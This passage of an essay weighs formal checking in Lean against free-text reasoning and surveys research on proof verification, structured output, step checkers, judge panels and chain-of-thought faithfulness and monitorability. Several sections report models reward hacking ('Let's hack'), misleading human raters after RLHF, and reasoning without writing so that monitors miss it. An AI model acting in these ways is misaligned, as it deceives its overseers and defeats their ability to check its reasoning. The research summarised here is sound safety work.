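The withdrawals alone are weak evidence for formal checking. A single mistake caused all three, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so it would not be surprising if the mistake fell among those without it by chance. OpenAI also found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, so people or models can find such errors without a complete formal proof. The way Lean works is a better argument, because its kernel rejects any step that a sign error makes invalid, however plausible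 the step looks, and no later result can build on it.

The repository reports formal proofs for about 42% of its main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Xena estimates that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which is a looser test. For about 38 of the 290 results that Xena counts as having code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

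OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs might contain errors. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the proofs Lean has not checked contain errors, possibly serious ones. The same article reports that another mathematician, Alex Townsend, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. This would have given mathematicians a set of results they could rely on while they examined the others, though the set would have been small in some fields. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts close to his own work in number theory and found seven of them relevant, but only one formally verified.

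### What is left for the reader

No mathematician can personally check every result they rely on, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". A careful reader of a prose proof has to follow every line or trust somebody who has. If the proof is written in Lean, the kernel checks the steps, and the reader can concentrate on the main statement and the definitions it uses. They still need to confirm that these match the paper, since Lean will also accept a proof of the wrong statement. Sienicki and Sienicki add a second comparison, between the theorem in the paper and the achievement its authors advertise. A formal proof cannot establish whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it.

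This can save a great deal of reading. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The organisation that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared full confidence in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, because Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already has the definitions it needs.

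Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena, the file with the theorem's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Some of these lines define the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If one of the groups had the wrong definition, the theorem would probably be false, and no proof of it should exist.

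Running the checker can also take more memory than a reviewer has. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Xena post's author tried to check the 13 million lines of code and ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. Reviewers without such a machine have to rely on someone else's report that the proof passed.

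A proof that is easy for Lean to check may explain very little to a person. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare Lean's finished terms to machine code, and argue that a list of tactics records how someone searched for a proof without clearly showing the structure of the argument. The formal proof can also differ from the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, this happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Readers who want to know why a theorem is true still need a good prose explanation, and many of the October manuscripts did not provide one. Infobae reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the paper about one of their favourite problems, according to a post by Lee.

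## The case for keeping free text

Defenders of free text say that readers in other subjects need prose as much as mathematicians do, because a strict format can leave out useful parts of an explanation. They also argue that a chain of thought is more informative than a proof written afterwards, because the model uses it while working. Finally, they say that other models can check prose without translating it into formulas.

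### What prose can carry

Suppose a doctor explains that a rash looks like ringworm and appeared soon after the patient got a kitten, but that it itches less than expected, so the doctor will reconsider the diagnosis if an antifungal cream hasn't helped in two weeks. This explanation is useful because it shows how sure the doctor is and what would change the diagnosis. It would not fit easily into an entailment tree, because "the patient has ringworm" does not follow from the doctor's observations. "The patient probably has ringworm" might, but then someone has to decide how much evidence "probably" requires. Some formal logics can handle probabilities, but they need numerical estimates that the doctor doesn't have.

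Analogies are also hard to express in a proof tree. Comparing a well-cut piece of clear quartz to a prism is helpful, but a tree has to state the connection as a premise, and Entailer's premise, that a quartz is a kind of prism, is false. Prose can also record ideas that the writer tried and gave up, which a proof tree leaves out.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, compared prose with formal languages on 66 sets of reasoning tasks. Models either answered in ordinary text or wrote a program in one of three formal languages, including Z3, for a computer to run. GPT-4o did better in text when a task involved humour, linguistic style or vague language, and better with Z3 when it involved strict logical rules. Most models did best in text overall. But the models had seen far more prose than formal code in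 training, and some of their programs failed to run. The results show what models could do in 2025, which may be less than the formal languages can express. The study measured correct answers, so it is only indirect evidence about which explanations are more useful.

### Text as working memory

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for preserving readable chains of thought because nearly all leading models have to pass a calculation through the text if it has enough consecutive steps. These models are Transformers, networks that process each token through a fixed series of layers. Later tokens can draw on what the network calculated for earlier ones, but a result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it again.

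Suppose a model has to follow a ball hidden under one of several cups through hundreds of swaps. It may be able to work out a few swaps in a single pass through its layers, but for a long enough sequence it has to write down where the ball is and continue from there. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks, Transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and that people can understand this text by default. Although the architecture creates the need to write, the text is readable because models learn to write from human text, and a model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings.

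The model uses the chain to reach its answer, so even a messy chain may contain evidence about the model, such as a plan to cheat, that a tidy proof written afterwards omits. Korbak and colleagues mainly want to detect such misbehaviour, and they cite models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. A reader can spot such a phrase without checking whether any step is valid. They also warn that a chain shows only part of the reasoning, and that a model may do the incriminating part without writing it out. Their argument is a good reason to keep the text, but not to assume it is complete or correct.

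The text is also useful only under certain conditions, which training can undermine. Rewarding a model for the content of its chain, even for using valid steps, may teach it to write text that looks good but reflects its reasoning less faithfully. This conflicts with the marking schemes that Mang and colleagues used to discourage flawed reasoning. Rewarding only final answers avoids that pressure, but with enough training the chains may drift away from readable English. New architectures could also let models reason at length without words. Korbak and colleagues think that supervising the steps might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify some loss in the chains' usefulness, but they ask developers to measure how readable and informative the chains remain. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an inexpensive method, in which a language model rates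 the chains.

### The cost of imposed formats

A strict format might also make the reasoning itself worse. Most tests of this idea use JSON, a format that puts each piece of information in a labelled field:

```
{"reasoning": "40 hours at $10 is $400, and 5 hours at $12 is $60.",
 "answer": 460}
```

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that structured output formats such as JSON often lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, though they could help with classification, where a format narrows the choice of answers. One cause was that GPT-3.5 Turbo, when asked to join the last letters of several words in JSON mode, always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not influence the answer.

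In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts were unequal. One JSON prompt told the model to use a tool but did not name the tool, mention JSON or list the fields. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with structured output than with free text on all three reasoning tasks, scoring 77% against 73% on the last-letter task, for example. Kurt's company, .txt, works on structured output and has an interest in the result, but Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated the test and largely confirmed Kurt's result. Castillo also tried GPT-4o-mini, which tracked shuffled objects correctly in 95% of cases in free text but only 80% to 90% in structured formats. Bad prompts therefore explained much of the original effect, but probably not all.

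In later tests, the loss of accuracy depended on the model. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested JSON and three other formats on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. All six models with downloadable weights lost accuracy on average, by about one to seven percentage points, when the prompt merely asked for the format. Three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost no accuracy on average under the same conditions. Grok and GPT-5.4 nano did better on the logic puzzles in every format, apparently because the template led them to work through the clues more reliably.

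Detailed formats also need longer instructions, which could themselves lower accuracy. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, separated the two effects by giving models equally detailed instructions for an answer in prose. These are the shares of difficult competition problems that they solved:

| Model | Brief request to think step by step | Detailed instructions, answer in prose | Detailed instructions, answer in JSON |
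|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan's explanation is that a model near the limit of its ability cannot handle the problem and the format together. But Sonnet and Haiku did equally well in free text, so it is hard to tell in advance which model is near its limit. Much of Haiku's drop came from responses that ran out of space, but GPT-4o-mini's drop persisted with four times as much space.

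The complexity of the format probably matters too. Haiku lost no accuracy when answering in JSON in the tests by Lee and colleagues, whose format had only two fields, for the reasoning and the answer. Fan's format also included the known values, an approach and a verification of the steps. Stronger models can lose accuracy too. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on a harder mathematics test, though the difference is only seven answers out of 133. Fan also cites a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

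None of these tests required models to write entailment trees or formal proofs, which demand more than a few labelled fields and so could reduce accuracy further. Lee and colleagues and Fan both found that models recovered most of the lost accuracy if they reasoned in prose first and filled in the format afterwards. Advocates of structure can adopt this remedy, but the tree is then a rewrite of the text the model used to find its answer, and may omit parts of it.

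### Checkers that read prose

VeriCoT's solver accepted only 15% of the chains about tax law. A checker that reads prose can at least assess the rest. This checker could be a model judge, which is a general language model instructed to look for mistakes, or a trained step checker, usually called a process reward model, which reads the question and the steps so far and estimates the probability that the steps contain an error.

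*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. It then labels the chain wrong from that step onward, because later steps may depend on the mistake. Suppose a chain states that a prism can split light, that quartz is a kind of prism, and then that quartz can split light. The training labels would be "correct" after the first step and "wrong" after the second and third, although the third follows from the first two. The checker learns to find the first error, but its score does not distinguish a false premise from an invalid step.

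Training commonly adjusts a checker to reduce a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability the checker gave to the right label. If a chain is wrong, a checker that gives a 10% probability of error gets a penalty of about 2.3, compared with 0.1 for one that gives 90%. But even a failed chain may contain many correct steps before its first mistake, so most of the training examples are correct steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that checkers therefore give too much credit to steps that sound fluent and plausible. Human readers are also likely to miss errors in such steps.

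Labels for training checkers are also hard to get, because experts have to read every step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a checker trained on automatically generated labels was very poor at locating errors. Most open step checkers were also trained on mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which tests checkers on logic and science, identifies only two open ones trained exclusively on other kinds of reasoning. This weakens the claim that free text suits any subject, because there would be few specialised checkers for the doctor's explanation.

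A common test, ProcessBench, asks a checker either to identify the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or to declare the whole solution correct. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions, a, and the accuracy on correct ones, b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A checker that accepts everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores 0. One that finds the first error in 60% of incorrect solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones scores 0.72.

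### How well they find mistakes

Early results on detecting errors in long chains were poor. He, Li and colleagues collected 1,236 chains by thinking models on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning for *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025). They divided each chain into sections, 16 on average, and people with postgraduate degrees marked the faulty ones. The best language model judge, GPT-4 Turbo, found about 57% of the faulty sections, but only about 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, was 41%. The best trained step checker scored 29%. Judges found calculation errors more easily than bad strategies, and they did worse on longer chains.

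Newer models are much better at finding unsupported steps, at least in short chains. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested models on 100 artificial chains of seven to ten steps. GPT-4o found the first unsupported step in 16% of them, and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%. Gemini judged 94.1% of individual steps correctly, so finding the first unsupported one was still harder than judging a single step.

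Errors remain harder to locate in long records. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests judges on records of models using tools, and their accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that leading models could often detect that a long task had gone wrong but could rarely locate the error. One reason may be that, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out, a plausible step may seem suspicious only when its consequences appear. For example, a misread price on line 2 of a chain might go unnoticed until line 9 gives an absurd total.

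Mathematical proofs give clearer evidence, because experts can say exactly what is wrong. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had GPT-5.4 mini read 200 AI-written competition proofs eight times each, and counted a step as flagged if the model flagged it in any reading. The model found around 90% of the faulty steps. In 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, it found roughly 60% of those errors. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, read 16 proofs from the second round of First Proof once each and found 54% of the errors that referees had identified.

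Barkallah and colleagues also had the model rewrite each proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language, before checking them separately. This raised the share of errors found in the First Proof set to 66%, with about the same share of false alarms. The set contains only 24 errors, so the gain is about three errors, but the method also beat direct reading on the research papers. The rewriting keeps the flexibility of prose while making the premises explicit, so the result also supports the case for structure. Because a rewrite can misrepresent the original proof, the method includes an optional step to compare the two.

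Judges also find it hard to decide how much an error matters. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six competition problems and asked models to mark the 48 results out of 7. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, two human experts agreed at 0.76. Models stayed below 0.70 even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. A model can disagree about marks without having missed the error, but some models were clearly too generous. Even with the solution and marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 marks too many on average.

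### Judges that make the writer's mistakes

Critics reply that a judge model built in the same way as the writer model may miss the same errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes how a GPT judge could give high scores to another GPT model's clinical text because both miss the same kind of error. He et al. found some evidence for this worry, as DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower at finding errors in its own chains of thought than in those of other models.

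*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how shared mistakes distort marking. Each judge model marked other models' final answers by comparing them with its own. It marked a wrong answer as correct if it had given the same one, so it consistently overrated models less accurate than itself. The judges compared only final answers, and a judge that reads the reasoning has more chances to detect a mistake.

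Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a group of ten. If n judges have an average correlation of r, a standard formula puts the number of independent judges that would provide as much information at

n / (1 + (n − 1)r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

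According to *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026), a separate study by Kohli found that nine judges were worth only about two.

Choosing judges of different kinds may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of judge made correlated errors, even in more advanced versions. Shared training is one possible cause, but vague marking rules or disagreement among the human raters could also make several judges appear wrong together. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with trusted labels before relying on a panel's agreement.

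A logic solver checks validity more independently, because it does not learn from text which steps sound plausible. Prover9, for example, rejected the QwQ-32B step that model judges had accepted. Defenders of free text can answer that a language model usually supplies the premises the solver is missing, and that a model similar to the one that wrote the reasoning may well add the same false premises.

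## Do hidden errors grow with model size?

A larger model usually makes fewer mistakes, which might seem to make checking less important. But readers may find the remaining mistakes harder to notice, and a larger model may also depend less on the text it writes. The claim that hidden errors grow with model size therefore involves three quantities:

- The error rate is the share of chains of thought that contain a false premise or an invalid step.
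- The miss rate is the share of those faulty chains that a reader accepts.
- Reliance is how far the text drives the model's answer.

Multiplying the error rate by the miss rate gives the share of all chains that have errors readers miss. Suppose 30% of a small model's chains are faulty and readers miss 20% of those, so 6% of all its chains have hidden errors. If 10% of a larger model's chains are faulty but readers miss 70% of those, the share is 7%. Hidden errors are then slightly more common in the larger model, even though it produces a third as many faulty chains.

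In this example, an accepted chain is still slightly less likely to be faulty if it comes from the larger model. If readers never reject a sound chain, they accept 76 of every 100 chains from the small model, of which 6 (7.9%) are faulty, and 97 of every 100 from the larger model, of which 7 (7.2%) are faulty.

This calculation does not include reliance, but if reliance falls, a reader who finds no errors learns less about why the model gave its answer.

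### How often the chains are wrong

On the same problems, newer models make far fewer mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote many more valid proofs than GPT-4o in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's test, and contradictory answers were much rarer in the strongest models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. But model generations differ in training as well as size, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of these models, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from size.

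The error rate in practice also depends on what people ask. Mathematicians now give models research problems that nobody would have given to GPT-4o, and a model that rarely fails at school mathematics may often fail at them.

Models can also give more wrong answers because they decline fewer questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The early models often avoided a question, while larger and more heavily trained ones were much more likely to give a plausible but wrong answer. For example, suppose an early model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, and a later one gets 65 right, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong. The later model is more accurate, and a slightly smaller share of its answers are wrong (32% instead of 33%), but its users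 see 30 wrong answers instead of 20.

### How often readers miss the mistakes

Zhou and colleagues also had people check the models' answers, and they frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. Even on the easiest questions, the models made some mistakes and people could not be relied on to spot them. The models are now several generations old, and the study graded answers instead of reasoning steps. It is good evidence that people miss plausible errors, but it does not show how the miss rate for faulty reasoning changes as a model grows.

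A second 2024 study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, measured the miss rate before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. In the study, people had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer to a question about a long passage, or a piece of program code, was correct.

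RLHF did not make the models better at either task, but it made people more likely to accept wrong responses, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the code. The models were the same size before and after, so size cannot explain the change. A likely explanation is that raters who can't tell in the time available whether a response is correct will reward whatever is convincing.

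This effect may be weaker in current reasoning models, because much of their training rewards correct final answers rather than persuasive ones. But this training can still reward flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

A recent test with a model as the reader also suggests that an explanation can make a fault harder to find. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra read records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The reader missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a log of actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of records or explain the difference. Looking for misconduct is a different task from looking for invalid steps, and Exame mentions other tests in which the written reasoning helped a monitor.

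Models can get better at checking reasoning as well as writing it. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, for example, Gemini 3.1 was much better than GPT-4o at finding unsupported steps. People don't get better at checking just because a new model is released, so they could miss a larger share of errors while models miss a smaller share.

### How far the text drives the answer

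The most direct evidence about model size concerns how much a model's answer relies on its chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered a model's chains of thought to see whether its answers changed. One problem said that 30% of "Huhulians" own at least one television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The correct answer is 0.30 × 0.24, or 7.2%. When a second model changed the 24% in the chain to 20%, the first model continued from the altered line and calculated 6%. Since 6% was not one of the options, it picked 4.67%, an answer clearly influenced by the altered text.

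For other questions, the chain of thought made little difference. In another test, the researchers cut chains short and asked the model to answer immediately. On three sets of school science questions, the chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on a set of algebra problems.

These tests used a model with 175 billion parameters. To compare it with smaller models, down to 810 million parameters, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute, the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They interpret a high share as a sign that the model would have reached its answer anyway and that the chain only justifies it afterwards. By this measure, the 175-billion-parameter model was less faithful than one with 13 billion parameters on seven of eight tasks.

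On six of the tasks, the share of unchanged answers fell with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then rose, so the 13-billion-parameter model was the most faithful. The researchers suspect that the smaller models were not capable enough to use a chain of thought, since writing one hardly improved their accuracy. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, larger models kept the same answer more often, and models of any given size did so more often when the sums were easier.

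Lanham and colleagues warn that they had no independent way to see how the models actually reasoned. A changed answer shows that the text had some influence, but it could still leave out something important.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model that is usually right both with and without its chain must often give the same answer. If it is right on a share a of the questions with a chain and a share b without one, its two answers match on at least a + b − 1 of them. On the easiest science questions, the largest model was right about 96% of the time either way, so its answers had to match on at least 92% of them, even if it had used every word of its chain.

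### The correction by Bentham and colleagues

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, identified another problem at the opposite end of the scale. A weak model may keep the same answer simply because it favours one letter, such as A, whatever the question. To correct for this, they shuffled the answer choices and measured how often the model picked the same letter as before, without a chain of thought either time. Their corrected score is

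U / N,

where U is the share of questions with the same answer with and without a chain, and N is the share with the same letter after the shuffle. A higher score is supposed to mean a less faithful model. Three imaginary models answering questions with four choices show how the correction works:

| Imaginary model | Same answer with and without a chain (U) | Same letter after the shuffle (N) | Corrected score (U / N) |
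|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Always right | 100% | 25% | 4 |

By the original measure, the model that always picks A seems completely unfaithful and the random guesser seems fairly faithful, although neither uses its chain. Bentham and colleagues' correction gives them the same score. It never lowers a score, because N is never more than 1. The scores of weak models can therefore fall only relative to those of stronger models, although Bentham and colleagues describe them as dropping.

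They applied both measures to three families of openly available models, using the same eight tasks as Lanham and colleagues:

- The Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, showed a V shape by the original measure, with the most faithful model at 1 billion parameters. The correction made the V much shallower, because most of the apparent unfaithfulness of the smallest models came from favouring a letter.
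- The Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, scored as less faithful as they grew, with or without the correction.
- The FLAN-T5 models showed no particular trend on their own. Adding the larger and more capable FLAN-UL2, with 20 billion parameters, produced a rise in unfaithfulness.

The V shape is therefore partly an artefact in at least one model family, and its lowest point is not always at 13 billion parameters. Bentham and colleagues could not test whether this also held for the original models because Anthropic had not released them.

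The Llama 2 result holds after the correction, but there is reason to doubt what it means, because the corrected score closely followed accuracy across all the models and tasks. The R² (the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for) was 0.74, compared with 0.025 for the original measure. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model must be less faithful, and conclude that the share of unchanged answers is a poor measure of faithfulness.

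The imaginary models suggest that some of the correlation comes from the formula. A model that is always right picks the correct answer's new letter when the options are reordered, so N falls to chance level and the score rises to 4, regardless of how much the chain affected the answer. Larger Llama 2 models would therefore tend to score as less faithful just because they are more accurate.

Lanham and colleagues can partly defend their low-compute measure. It ranked the eight tasks in much the same order as their test with planted mistakes, which does show whether a model follows its text. But they ran that test only on the largest model. Planting the same mistakes in the chains of small and large models would be a better way to study the effect of size, particularly if the models were equally accurate on the questions.

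### Reasoning without writing

Another way to study reliance is to test how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any working. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain with rows of dots, which gave the model as many tokens to process but no text to reason in. The dots did not improve accuracy, so the model did not seem to use the extra tokens for useful unwritten calculations.

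More recent models can do much more without a chain of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests leading models before their release, found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives figures for mathematics problems that the models had to solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only problems estimated to take about six minutes at most.

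Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied where this ability comes from. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Models whose perplexity was lower after their initial training on large amounts of text were better at reasoning without a chain.

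This finding links unwritten reasoning to model size, because larger models usually predict text better. But more or better training data also lowers perplexity, so a small new model may reason better without a chain of thought than a large old one.

Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gives the example of looped transformers, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses. These models pass each token through the same layers several times, so they can carry out more consecutive steps before they have to write anything. A developer could therefore increase unwritten reasoning without adding parameters.

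These results narrow the scope of Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model has to use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks. The argument still holds for problems a model can't solve without writing out its reasoning, but there are fewer of those than there were. For example, a current model almost certainly doesn't need a chain of thought to say whether quartz can split light.

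A model that can solve a problem without a chain of thought may still rely on the chain when it writes one. For this reason, OpenAI calls the ability to reason without a chain an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor. A model can also need its chain and still leave out something that matters. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports such failures in four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

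People who want readable reasoning can sometimes choose a smaller model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model reasoning at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. However, a human reader then has more text to check.

### Which parts of the claim hold

If the error rate falls from 30% to 10%, the share of faulty chains that readers miss must more than triple before hidden errors increase, which is impossible if readers already miss over a third. Hidden errors also cannot be more common than errors, so if only 5% of chains are faulty, at most 5% can contain a hidden error. On any fixed set of problems, a model that keeps improving must therefore eventually produce fewer hidden errors. It is more plausible that hidden errors grow with model size on problems at the limit of a model's ability, where mistakes remain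 common and few readers know enough to find them.

The experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues shows that training can raise the miss rate, but there is no comparable evidence that size does. The best-supported part of the claim is that stronger models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. This makes it less safe to assume that a chain shows how the model reached its answer, even when every step is correct.

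## What a checker lets through

A checker can establish at most that one formula follows from others. Critics of formal checking object that testing the steps only shifts errors to the premises and the translation into formulas, which the checker cannot test.

If a formal statement passes, the English sentence it was translated from is guaranteed to be true only if the premises are true and the two have the same meaning. This match in meaning is called translation fidelity. No rule of inference can establish it, because the meaning of an English sentence depends partly on what its readers take for granted. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, contrast this with ordinary software, which a programmer can at least run on test cases. (Their "faithfulness" is translation fidelity, and has nothing to do with how a model reached its answer.)

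### One theorem in three versions

Mohammad and Sheikh's main example is the extreme value theorem, which says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints included. Here are their three Lean versions, cut down to the conditions on the left and the conclusion on the right:

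```
A:  IsCompact K, K.Nonempty, ContinuousOn f K  ⊢  ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
B:  IsCompact K, ContinuousOn f K              ⊢  ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
C:  IsCompact K, K.Nonempty, ContinuousOn f K  ⊢  ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, but only A is right. The conclusion of A is that K contains a point x where f is at least as large as at every other point of K.

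Version B omits the condition that K is not empty. The empty set is compact and every function on it is continuous, but it has no point at which f could reach a maximum. B is therefore false and can't be proved, but trying to prove it may lead someone to the missing condition.

Version C swaps "there is an x" and "for every y", so x can depend on y. C means only that for each point y, there is some point x with f(x) ≥ f(y), and choosing x = y proves this. The conclusion holds even for f(x) = x on the open interval (0, 1), where f has no maximum. Lean would accept a proof of C, and a reader told that Lean had verified the extreme value theorem would be misled.

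Requiring a proof therefore stops false translations but not trivially true ones. Mohammad and Sheikh tested this on more than 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements, many with errors that they had planted according to fixed rules. The table shows how many errors each method found when it wrongly flagged about 3% of accurate translations:

| Planted error | Attempting a proof | Language model as judge | Mohammad and Sheikh's method |
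|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 62% | 67% | 93% |
| Altered quantifiers | 46% | 74% | 94% |
| Wrong type of object | 18% | 42% | 66% |

An example of the last kind of error is using natural numbers where the sentence means integers. This can change the result of a subtraction, because Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers.

Their method generates test statements that should follow from the English sentence or imply it, then uses Lean to check whether each has the same relation to the translation. The results are good, but the underlying definition of accuracy has a problem. Mohammad and Sheikh count a translation as accurate if it is provably equivalent to the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. A and C are both theorems, and any two theorems are provably equivalent, since each can be proved whether or not one assumes the other, so C counts as an accurate translation.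 The method can distinguish A from C only because it gives Lean 30 seconds per test, which is often too short to prove a consequence of A without using A.

### How often translations go wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. A translation compiled if Lean accepted it as well-formed. It counted as accurate if two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also each gave it at least 9 out of 10.

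The gap between the share of translations that compiled and the share the judges accepted ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gap, but only about 29% of its translations compiled, so a small gap is not necessarily a sign of skill. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and revise its work using error messages, had the largest gap. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but the judges accepted only 57.7%.

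Three people then reviewed all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but were rejected by the judges. The majority agreed that 54 were wrong, or about 27% of all the agent's translations that compiled. The error messages seem to be partly responsible, since a model that edits a statement until the errors stop may end up with one that compiles but means something different. Across different versions of the agent, access to error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by 49 percentage points, but the share that the judges accepted by only 27.

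Trying to prove the agent's translations would expose some of these mistakes. In one textbook statement, a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library, Mathlib, assigns an inverse to every matrix, using the zero matrix for those that have none. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the agent's translation but does not contain the identity, so the translation is false. In another case, the agent turned a condition about loops into one that always holds, leaving the claim that an analytic function has a logarithm exactly when it is never zero. This is also false, because g(z) = z is never zero on the complex plane without 0 but has no logarithm there.

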